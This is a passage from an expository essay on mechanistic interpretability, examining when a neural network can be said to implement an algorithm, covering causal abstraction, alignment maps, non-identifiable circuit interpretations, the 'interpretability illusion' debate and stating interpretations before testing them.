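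A table with inputs has branches, which make it much harder to imitate. Rescorla's *A Theory of Computational Implementation* gives the example of a lift with two floors and four buttons. An ordinary rock doesn't implement the lift's table, because a system does so only if it has such buttons and a door, and if pressing "up" while it was on the first floor with the door closed would take it to the second.

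This partly answers Searle too. Rescorla agrees that the signs in a program have no meaning of their own and that people's practice determines which instructions they express. But once people have settled that, whether the lift would follow the instructions is a fact about the lift. Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, which mentions causal relations among a program's states, could probably rule out the claim that walls run Wordstar. He denied only that it would make computation a physical feature like mass. An observer of networks can accept that, as long as some claims about which procedure a network carries out are false.

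However, adding inputs isn't enough. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, while another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 either way. Chalmers shows that the first machine also implements the prime-tester, provided it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. The record puts it in a different physical state after each series of inputs, so an observer can label each state with the stage the prime-tester would have reached.

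Chalmers therefore adds a requirement about parts. A stage in column addition has several components, such as the digits written so far and the carry. Each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system and change as the procedure prescribes, whatever values the others have. A system could fake this only if every component recorded the states of all the components at every step. Such fakes are logically possible, but nobody will ever encounter one, because a system with three components would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

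He was less sure that components need separate regions, because ordinary computers move the contents of a memory location from place to place. But he saw a danger in dropping the requirement altogether, since dividing the system into components adds no constraint if each component's value can depend on the state of the whole system through an arbitrary mapping. This is a practical problem for trained networks, because researchers who look for variables in rotated coordinates have given up separate regions and need some other limit on the mapping.

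### A theorem about networks

Sutter and colleagues proved what happens without such a limit. Their theorem is about interchange interventions, so it covers what the network would do under those interventions as well as what it does. It also gives each variable of the procedure a coordinate that no other variable uses. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts, even if the list never ends.
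2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of that layer's activations leads to that answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the procedure. It has a unit for each variable, in layers that follow the order of the steps, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

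Given these assumptions, any procedure that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. Under that map, every interchange intervention gives the output the procedure predicts. The assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited-precision activations almost certainly satisfies the second assumption.

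The small version of the equality task, with objects that are 0 or 1, shows why the theorem holds. Each of the 16 inputs is numbered by its value as a binary numeral, so (1,1,0,0) is 12 and (1,0,1,0) is 10. If a layer produces a different pattern of activation for each input, the map can translate each pattern into three coordinates, one for B1 (whether the first pair matches), one for B2 (whether the second pair matches) and one spare. Each coordinate holds the input's number, so the base input (1,1,0,0) becomes (12, 12, 12) and the source (1,0,1,0) becomes (10, 10, 10).

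Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so an observer can read any variable from it. If the experimenter swaps B1, the result is (10, 12, 12). No input produces this combination, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. The combination also determines the procedure's prediction. The first pair of input 10 differs and the second pair of input 12 matches, so the answer should be "not alike". The designer therefore assigns (10, 12, 12) to a pattern of activations that no input produces and that leads to "not alike". The third assumption guarantees at least one pattern with the right answer. Slight changes to that pattern don't alter the answer, so there are infinitely many more, enough for every swap.

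The general proof repeats this layer by layer. It requires only that different inputs produce different activations in the network and that every answer can be reached from every layer, while the map computes the comparisons.

Every coordinate records the whole input, so this is the kind of fake implementation that Chalmers thought too large to build. It needs no extra room here because a real number has infinitely many digits. Actual computers store activations to a limited number of digits, so strictly speaking the theorem is about idealised networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard nonetheless regard it as a stronger argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because philosophers had assumed that causal and counterfactual requirements would rule out such results.

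### Maps for untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't provide a way to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on examples of swaps and scored them on swaps not used in training. For the non-linear maps, they used reversible networks, which can convert activations into new coordinates and back without losing information.

The nearly perfect scores of non-linear maps on the equality task came from trained networks. More worryingly, the most complex maps still scored over 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. That score was for the procedure that makes both comparisons, where chance is about 50%.

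They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 and 410 million weights. The models had to complete passages such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate procedure uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the procedure perfectly with untrained models of every size. After training, the maps aligned it less well with the two smallest models. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of such small models crowd together late in training, which makes the necessary information harder to extract.

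These results go beyond the theorem because it assumes that the network solves the task, and an untrained model doesn't. A model that can't do the task can still get a perfect score, because the score is based on outputs after a swap, and the map can supply the right answer itself when it translates the swapped coordinates back into activations.

The search failed for the procedure that only copies the first object before the final step, with accuracy near 50% for every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure. They ran 1.28 million inputs through the network and found no two with the same activations, so the first object was still recoverable in principle. But inputs for which both comparisons come out the same had very similar activations. In the third layer, the smallest distance between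 the activations of two such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different results. A map has to distinguish these near-identical activations to recover the object. A map trained on 1,000 swaps got over 99% of those swaps right, but one trained on 1.28 million got no more than 55% of its training swaps right. The map was probably too small for the complicated function that the proof describes.

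Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the necessary maps are strikingly hard to find. That is true for the procedure that copies the first object, but the same kind of map succeeded almost perfectly for the other two.

The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. In the main language-model experiment, the test sentences were new but used names that had appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues repeated it with the largest model, training the map on one set of names and testing it on an entirely different set. They could no longer align the procedure with the untrained model, even with complex maps, apparently because the earlier map had depended on particular names. For the trained model, non-linear maps still aligned perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

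The equality task shows the limits of using this to recognise a genuine implementation. The objects there were lists of random numbers, so practically every object in the test was new, yet the maps still scored over 80% on untrained networks. A reversible network can learn to compare two short lists of numbers, so when a map works on new inputs, the map itself may have learned the general rule, rather than the network being studied. Running the same search on an untrained network helps to distinguish these cases, because a score that the map also reaches there is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

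### Limits on the map

An obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this, from an experiment in which they knew the right answer. The input is three pairs of objects, and p, q and r stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The network has to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)". One procedure computes "p and q" and "q and r" separately and then combines them, while another computes "q" and "p or r" and combines those. Both procedures always give the same output, so no test of outputs could distinguish them.

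Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first procedure's variables in its second layer, and another to encode the rival procedure's variables. They then searched each network for both procedures.

| Procedure built into the network | Linear map, built-in procedure | Linear map, other procedure | Non-linear map, either procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | Perfect | About 75% | Nearly perfect |
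| "q", "p or r" | Perfect | About 65% | Perfect |

The linear maps identified the procedure the researchers had built into each network, while the non-linear maps found both procedures in both networks. This was an easy case for linear maps, however, because training had placed each variable in whole units. They could miss a procedure whose variables a network stores non-linearly, as in the onion representations of small recurrent networks.

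Linear maps may also lead to the opposite error. In the language models, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own skill but was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may contribute something of its own. Sutter and colleagues say these results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, though they can't justify this formally. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. Otherwise researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way of doing that.

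One could instead require the states to be natural. State a in Putnam's construction is a collection of minutes from a rock's history that hardly anyone would group together for another purpose. Chalmers declined to use this objection because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. Kripke's critics faced a similar difficulty when they claimed that addition is a more natural function than quaddition.

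Other philosophers hold that a state must have a meaning before it can take part in a computation. Jerry Fodor's slogan was "no computation without representation". On this view, a hidden state could implement B1 only if it already meant that the first pair matches. This requirement would rule out many contrived maps if there were an independent way to find out what hidden states mean. But on a common account, which Geiger and colleagues share at least in part, an internal state gets its meaning from its causal role in a procedure. Using that meaning to decide which procedure the network carries out would be circular. The proposal therefore needs a different account of what hidden states mean.

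### Asking more of an explanation

Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the theorem's consequence. They think of causal explanation in terms of control, so explaining a behaviour means knowing what would change it. Even a contrived alignment map translates every intervention on the procedure into an operation on the network that has the predicted effect. They are inclined to count this as implementation, but deny that every true claim of implementation explains much.

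They illustrate the difference with a circuit in which D1 compares the first pair without affecting the output, and D2 computes the overall answer in one step. Under a non-linear map, this circuit counts as implementing the procedure with two comparisons, but the interventions are peculiar. To set B1 to 1, an experimenter has to fix D1 at 1 and also rebuild part of the circuit, replacing the mechanism of D2 with one that compares only the last two objects. (The paper labels this as setting B1 to 0, but the values it gives are those for 1.)

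Many people will feel that the circuit doesn't really make the two comparisons. Geiger and colleagues trace this feeling to what people expect of a good explanation. They think that someone who cared only about the existing circuit and a fixed list of inputs could hardly ask for more than the map provides. But people usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases, or after further training. Often they can't define the task precisely.

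Suppose a child can do the equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should immediately be able to do the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows, because only the comparison of arrows is new. A learner built like the rival circuit has no separate result for the second pair, so it would have to learn the overall answer again for each combination of kinds. With shapes, faces and arrows, the child needs three comparisons and one final step, while the rival needs nine separate functions, one for each choice of kinds in the first and second pairs.

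The two procedures therefore support different predictions about new cases but agree on all the old ones. The map that makes the rival circuit look like the child can't make D2 handle arrows, so it doesn't give the circuit this advantage. Geiger and colleagues conclude that an interpretation used for prediction must use states that the system itself works with, so that a new input can enter the procedure at the right place. They suggest that this may partly justify restricting maps to linear ones, but they expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

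They cite evidence from a 2025 study of language models by Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate the variables of a procedure inside a model. The researchers then used those variables to predict the model's behaviour on altered versions of the task. One task asks whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira or Canadian dollars. The variables helped to predict how well the model would do, even for alterations where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model was right when it applied its existing procedure to the new input.

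Predicting the model's ordinary answers on new inputs is a better test of an interpretation than checking whether a map still works on new swaps. A powerful map can supply missing steps when it translates a swapped state back into activations, but the model's ordinary answers don't pass through the map, so an interpretation that predicts them must capture something about the model. Failure on new inputs is harder to interpret, because a network might carry correctly for numbers of up to 30 digits and still be unable to process a thirty-first. In that case, the failure would limit the range over which the network adds by carrying, but it wouldn't show that the network uses another method within that range.

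## When several interpretations pass the same tests

The theorem that every network implements every algorithm depends on a freedom that most researchers don't allow themselves, since they look for a procedure in whole units or in weighted sums of units. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether these ordinary methods lead to a single interpretation, using networks so small that a computer could list the candidates. They borrowed the term "identifiable" from statistics to describe a method whose standards leave exactly one explanation of a given behaviour. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations meet those standards.

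### Listing every explanation of a small network

Researchers usually follow one of two strategies. One, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what", is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. Nikankin and colleagues did this for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. The other, "what-then-where", is to start from an algorithm and look for internal states that behave like its variables, as distributed alignment search does.

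Méloux and colleagues found that neither strategy gave a unique explanation. When they started with circuits, more than one circuit reproduced the behaviour, and a single circuit had more than one interpretation. When they started with algorithms, more than one algorithm fit the network, and a single algorithm fit in more than one place.

Their main task was XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each. To find circuits, they deleted units and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a separate network. They then checked which logic gate each remaining unit could be computing. A logic gate is a simple function of 0s and 1s, such as AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. A unit qualified as a gate if some cut-off split its activations into high (1) and low (0) in the pattern the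 gate requires. For the other strategy, they wrote down formulas for XOR and tested every group of units as a possible location for the intermediate results, accepting only an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

In one such network, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers tried only two algorithms on the same network, and both fitted perfectly, with a combined 159 alignments.

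They then repeated the search on many networks. The table gives medians for different sizes and averages for training with and without random noise in the inputs.

| Networks | Interpretations of circuits | Alignments with algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Two units per hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Five units per hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |
| Three units, trained without noise | 107,000 | 9.86 |
| Three units, trained with noise | 285,000 | 9.89 |

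No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. The circuit counts may be too low, because the search skipped circuits that included most of the network.

Training the networks to a far lower error only slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Noise roughly halved the number of circuits but gave each one about seven times as many interpretations. The counts fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, though not reliably beyond four. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, searched its last few layers, and found 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy tasks, although those last layers were tiny.

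### Two readings of the same two units

For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of a single circuit. Two of them disagree about a pair of units in the first hidden layer, which can be called U and V. Judging by the cut-offs in the list, both units are most active when neither input is 1, less active when one input is 1, and least active when both are. An observer who wants to read such a unit as a 0 or a 1 can therefore put the cut-off in either of two places:

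| Inputs | Activation of U and of V | Lower cut-off: "not both" | Higher cut-off: "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | High | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | Middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | Low | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 when "not both" is 1 and "neither" is 0. In the first interpretation, U computes "not both" and V computes "neither". In the second, U and V swap roles. In each, later units combine the two results to produce XOR. Both interpretations match the activations and give the right output for all four inputs, but they can't both be right about what U computes.

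The two interpretations predict different results for an interchange intervention. If the base input is 0 and 0, the source input is 0 and 1, and only U is copied from source to base, U's activation drops from high to middle. Under the first interpretation, U still gives 1 for "not both" and V still gives 1 for "neither", so the output should stay at 0. Under the second, U now gives 0 for "neither" while V still gives 1 for "not both", so the output should become 1. The method that produced the 24 interpretations never makes such a swap and only checks that the activations on ordinary inputs fit the gates.

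Méloux and colleagues ran the algorithm-first search, which does make swaps, on the same network. In every perfect alignment they list, V holds "not both" or its opposite, while U or a third unit, W, holds "neither" or its opposite. This agrees with the second interpretation and counts against the first. The evidence is not quite decisive, because they made the swaps in the whole network and the two interpretations concern a circuit without W.

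The same lists show that some of the rivals differ less than the totals suggest. The 24 interpretations come from only six choices of cut-offs. Each choice gives four interpretations because certain combinations of 0s and 1s never reach the later units, and the method accepts a gate regardless of what it would output for those combinations. The researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR on this network, and four had perfect alignments. Those four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which value is labelled 1.

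The alignments to U and W also conflict less than they appear to. Swapping either unit alone has the effect that the formula predicts for the variable "neither". An alignment that mentions only one of them is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out a unit that affects the output. Méloux and colleagues count the two alignments as incompatible because they place the same variable in different units, but it seems more natural to conclude that both units carry it.

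The problem remains, because a researcher who used only the first strategy would have no reason to prefer one reading of U to the other. Real research projects often stop after finding one circuit and one plausible reading of it.

### Rival groups of units in language models

Researchers can test every subset of a small group of units in a language model, even though nobody can list all of the model's circuits. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. The test questions required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to its capital. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected units from a run on the first step alone into a run on the full question. In 28 of 32 cases, spread over three small models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer (such as "France") to the final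 one ("Paris"). Copying the activations of 12 random units never had this effect.

In 17 of those 28 cases, two subsets with no unit in common could each change the preference alone. This happened in 13 of 15 cases in which the model had been less confident of its answer, but in only 4 of 13 in which it had been more confident. (Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.)

A plausible explanation is that the effects of the units roughly add up, as Yavuz also found. Any subset with a large enough combined effect will then change the answer, and a less confident model needs a smaller effect. If so, both subsets are consistent with the claim that all 12 units contribute, and they conflict only if someone presents one of them as *the* mechanism.

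Another experiment by Yavuz shows that a group of units can pass the usual checks without containing the information an observer would expect. Setting 12 units to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random units to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 units' activations with their values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Those activations were nearly constant from question to question, so the units can hardly have held information about a particular capital.

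*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports signs of non-identifiability in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. So far, the problem has persisted in larger models, though these studies concern rival circuits and groups of units more than rival algorithms.

### Interventions that open a dormant path

The rivals so far can all be found by correct experiments. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that an intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason, by making the network use a path that it doesn't normally use. Their simplest example has one input, x, and three hidden units:

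h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2 × h2 + h3

The network copies its input to its output through h3. Nothing reads h1, and h2 is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but has the same value for every input.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping h3 changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. An experimenter can also rotate the coordinates, as distributed alignment search does, and swap the sum h1 + h2 while keeping the difference h1 − h2. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at 1, so h1 is now 3 and h2 is 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is again 5. The swap works because h1 contains information about the input and h2 affects the output, although neither normally carries that information from the input to the output.

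Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of task as the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. They searched for a direction that records which name came first. They looked in a multilayer perceptron layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

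| What the experimenter copies | Perceptron layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying only the learned direction in the perceptron layer had a considerable effect, but copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. They concluded that the direction in the perceptron layer was an "interpretability illusion" and the one in the residual stream was genuine. They also showed that edits to a model's facts can work in much the same way, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where causal tracing hadn't located them.

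Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They noted that the direction in the perceptron layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as finding nothing. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce the source's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues also applied the test for illusions to h3 in the three-unit network, the direction everyone considers genuine. It failed too, because the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5 after they removed its disconnected part.

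That calculation works only if the remaining part of the direction is left shorter than the original. Makelov and colleagues define a swap for directions of length 1. If one rescales the remaining part to that length, the output is 5 again, but it is then also 5 for the supposedly illusory direction. With or without this rescaling, the test doesn't single out h3 in this network, so the reply succeeds against the example, though for a slightly different reason. The reply is weaker against the GPT-2 result, which also relies on the finding that the whole layer doesn't produce the effect.

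In the three-unit network, swapping h1 + h2 raises the output by 4, swapping h1 − h2 lowers it by 4, and swapping h3 raises it by 4. The network can therefore be described either as copying x once or as computing x − x + x. Wu and colleagues regard both as correct abstractions. Makelov and colleagues accept that a rotation makes the illusory direction look like the genuine one, and admit that the "ground truth" is hard to define. But they think GPT-2's perceptron layer is unlikely to contain two strong signals that happen to cancel. They found illusory directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which suggests that the directions don't reflect anything the layer has learned.

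*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* later made the dispute more precise. It calls a state divergent if the network doesn't produce it naturally, such as h1 = 3 and h2 = 2 above. Common methods of intervention often create divergent states. Some are harmless because the later layers treat them as they would treat natural ones. Others activate hidden paths, and may give the expected output in one context and a different output in another. Whether divergence matters depends on the claim, because a divergent state can show what a layer is able to cause and still be misleading about what normally happens there. The researchers reduced the divergence by penalising unnatural states during the search, without reducing accuracy, but they had no general way to identify the harmful cases.

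Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose using the effect of copying the whole state at the same place as a standard of comparison. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on. They prove that if one divides a state into perpendicular parts, their effects approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the other way. In one small model that judged film reviews, a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest of the state must have pushed it back by about twice the whole state's effect.

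The usual objective for distributed alignment search favors directions with the largest possible effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used it, directions at many places inside the networks had larger effects than the whole state, sometimes where copying the whole state had no significant effect. Most of this excess disappeared when they aimed for the effect of the whole input instead. These results support the suspicion about GPT-2's perceptron layer, where the direction's effect was 46.7% and the whole state's was −8%. But the direction in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues presented as a success, also exceeds its whole state, with 140.7% compared to 123.6%. An excess is therefore a reason to distrust the size of an effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction has no role.

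### Does one of the rivals have to be right?

One response is that no fact about a network determines which of the rival interpretations is correct. Méloux and colleagues mention a parallel in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises the search for a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which level is the real one, because a part at one level can have its own mechanism at the level below.

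This is a good answer when one description is more detailed than the other, as the clock and the pizza are each more detailed than the abstract procedure that covers both. It doesn't help with U and V, because the two readings describe the same units at the same level. Copying U counts against the view that no fact decides between these readings, because they predict different results for that experiment. The view is more convincing for rivals that predict the same result for every possible intervention, such as two formulas that differ only in which value is labeled 1, but it is doubtful that such rivals are different interpretations.

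Other researchers think there is a right answer but current tests are too weak to find it. Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the simplest circuit isn't enough, because one extra unit is a poor reason to dismiss a quite different explanation. They suggest that an interpretation should have to account for every part of the network, and give a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. In the XOR network, this requirement would rule out the alignments that mention only U or only W. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms from observations more rigorously, so that separate findings can build on each other.

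A network would count against stricter tests if two interpretations of it met every reasonable requirement and still contradicted each other. The small networks aren't a clear case, because each of their thousands of explanations passed only one kind of test. A stricter test would also be suspect if it rejected a procedure that experimenters had built into a network. Méloux and colleagues add that some of the searches may be too hard for any computer to complete. That would explain why researchers can't find the right answer, but it wouldn't show that there is none.

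On the pragmatic view, an interpretation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control what a network does. Williams and colleagues judge ways of dividing a network largely by this standard, and by whether they help people understand the causes of its behavior. Méloux and colleagues think the pragmatic view settles the dispute over illusions, because the directions found by distributed alignment search allow people to control the network.

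That conclusion seems hasty, because success at either prediction or control doesn't guarantee success at the other. Someone who wants GPT-2 to favour the other name can make some use of the direction in the perceptron layer. But it would mislead someone who wants to know where the model normally keeps track of the order of the names, because copying that layer as a whole doesn't transfer the information. Similarly, someone who wants to change the XOR network's output through U has to know which reading of U is right. In such cases, even the pragmatic standard requires choosing between the rival interpretations.

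The strongest evidence against the pragmatic view would be a case where two interpretations worked equally well in every test, but only one still worked in a new context. The hidden paths described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* show how this could happen. A pragmatist could reply that the failed interpretation had never met the standard. But the standard would then cover untested cases, and an observer would need some reason to trust one interpretation more than the other before testing those cases.

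## Stating the interpretation before the test

An experiment can refute an interpretation written down beforehand, but agreement with the results shows very little if the observer fitted the interpretation to them afterwards. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field to include only falsifiable explanations. In practice, an observer can leave so many choices open that almost any result would count as success. Putnam did this when he translated the rock's states only after the rock had gone through them.

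### Copeland's condition and Scheutz's wall

In *What is computation?*, the philosopher Jack Copeland (1996) tried to rule out such translations. He held that a thing computes if it executes an algorithm, and that an observer shows this with a labelling scheme, which picks out parts of the thing and provides a way to tell what each part stands for at any moment. Searle's wall runs Wordstar under such a scheme. An observer records the contents of every storage location in a real computer while it runs Wordstar, then assigns those contents, moment by moment, to whatever states the parts of the wall are in.

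In *Do Walls Compute After All?*, Scheutz lists three faults that Copeland found in this construction. All the computing took place in the real computer, and the observer only copied the record onto the wall. The labels apply only to the recorded period. Nobody can use them to work out what the wall would have done if the user had pressed a different key.

Copeland therefore accepted only what he called honest models, in which the labelling must not be made after the event and must support true claims about how the machine would behave in other circumstances. Campbell and Yang explain in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* that, to meet the first condition, someone must be able to specify the labelling before the machine runs and know that it will fit.

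Scheutz replied in 1998 with a wall that he thought met both conditions. One simple automaton reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. For the string 101, it goes through the states even, odd, odd, even. Scheutz treats the wall's surface as the place where input arrives and its interior as the machine, and divides the time into intervals. He lets the surface's states in successive intervals, whatever they are, stand for 1, then 0, then 1. He lets the interior's states stand for even, odd, odd and even, because the automaton's table prescribes that sequence for that input.

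Scheutz argued that the recipe for this labelling is fixed beforehand for every possible input, so the labelling is not made after the event. He considered the other condition "vacuously satisfied", since the labels are defined only for one string at a time. He also doubted that this condition should be imposed at all, because even a real PC stops following its program in a strong magnetic field.

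The recipe exists in advance, but nobody can apply it by examining the wall. To label the last state of the interior "even", the observer has to count the 1s, which is the task the wall is supposed to perform. Copeland's complaint that the computing happens elsewhere still applies. So stating an interpretation before the test isn't enough. The observer must also be able to translate the machine's states without first working out what the procedure would do. The magnetic field gives a reason to state the conditions under which the machine should work, such as the mechanical adder's wheels turning freely. Scheutz thought he had shown only that a satisfactory theory of implementation was still missing, not that Searle was right.

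Campbell and Yang raise a different criticism, that even on Copeland's account every deterministic physical system computes some function. The solar system, for example, turns the positions of the planets at one time into their later positions, according to the laws of motion. Campbell and Yang willingly accept this result. It is also harmless for an observer with a particular rule in mind, because it doesn't imply that the solar system adds numbers by carrying.

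The timing problem also arises with networks, though in a milder form, because distributed alignment search fits its map to the results of swaps. An observer can address this by deciding beforehand what kind of map the search may use, then freezing the fitted map and testing it on new swaps.

### What to write down

The table lists what an observer should fix before the test. The last column gives an example for a network with three hidden layers of 16 units that solves the equality task. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any published study.

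| What to fix | Risk if it stays open | Illustration for the equality task |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its steps | The observer can switch to whichever equivalent procedure scores best | Compare the first pair (B1), compare the second pair (B2), and answer "alike" if the two results agree |
| Where to look | With enough places to try, one may fit by luck | The first hidden layer, with four rotated coordinates for B1 and four for B2 |
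| Permitted maps | A powerful map can carry out the steps itself | One rotation for all inputs, fitted on 10,000 swaps and then frozen |
| Inputs | Easy inputs can hide failures | New random objects; in half the swaps, the procedure predicts a changed answer |
| Pass mark | Any score above chance can look like success | The predicted answer after at least 95% of 5,000 new swaps of B1, and the same for B2 |
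| Rivals | Another procedure may explain the result equally well | If the layer holds the objects without having compared them, a second rotation should find the first object within B1's coordinates; its accuracy must stay below 60% |
| Controls | The search may succeed on any network | The same search on ten untrained networks must stay below 60% |

Suppose swaps of B1 give the predicted answer 98% of the time and swaps of B2 only 80%. The interpretation has failed, although both scores are far above the 50% expected by chance. The observer may then propose that the network makes only the first comparison separately. The results suggested this new interpretation, so it needs a test with new swaps.

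A good statement of the interpretation also predicts the network's mistakes. An observer could give the network two slightly different objects and predict that, whenever it answers wrongly, the coordinates for B1 will indicate "same". If the network used a lookup table or a one-step procedure, there would be no reason to expect this.

The choice of 95% is arbitrary, but some number is needed, and standard statistics can help. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three requirements into formal tests: that a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, that the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and that the circuit has no superfluous parts. It applies these tests to six circuits from earlier research.

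### Why such statements are hard to write

An observer can test only for procedures that someone has thought of. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this as a clear limitation of causal abstraction, because researchers who test the wrong hypotheses might miss the actual causal structure. Sharkey and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a related problem with probes. Researchers need a well-defined concept to probe for, and the probe may detect only something correlated with that concept.

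A network may also use categories that nobody has named. Researchers probed the Othello model for black and white discs when the right categories were "mine" and "yours", but those are at least ordinary words. It is hard to imagine anyone proposing the five circles that a network uses for addition modulo 113 before looking at its weights.

There are also too many candidate explanations to test one by one. Even a tiny network for XOR had tens of thousands. For a complicated task, it is hard to find even one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a complete procedure for predicting the next word is hard to write down. Starting from circuits may not help, because a search for the important parts of the model may return the whole model.

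The most general objection is that a short rule may never cover all the exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that anyone could condense the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph. If that were possible, they argue, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. They quote the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. An explanation that keeps only the main features loses the unusual cases, which they consider essential for performance and safety. They add that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes people can understand.

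Their essay in AI Frontiers also gives examples of interpretations that failed later tests. In 2021, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a unit in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different dataset. Saliency maps, meant to highlight the parts of a picture that matter to a model's decision, hardly changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding a group of units in the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla that seemed to be involved in one task, but the group did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that researchers should study broad patterns of activity instead of individual mechanisms, much as meteorologists don't track single molecules.

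Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, doesn't name this essay but replies to the general view that complex networks can't be interpreted. He points out that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists are not daunted by studying. He grants that current methods may not be good enough, but takes this as a reason to look for better ones. He also admits that interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer.

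Potts's comparison is weaker than it looks in one respect, because people build the training process, not the procedure it produces. But researchers can read and change every weight in a network, and biologists have nothing comparable. The argument about terabytes counts more against a short explanation of everything a model does than against a short explanation of how it handles a particular task over a stated range. Working at a higher level doesn't remove the need to state an interpretation in advance, since meteorologists also commit to forecasts before the weather arrives. The failed examples support this, because the researchers could have specified at the start inputs and controls such as a different dataset and a randomised network.

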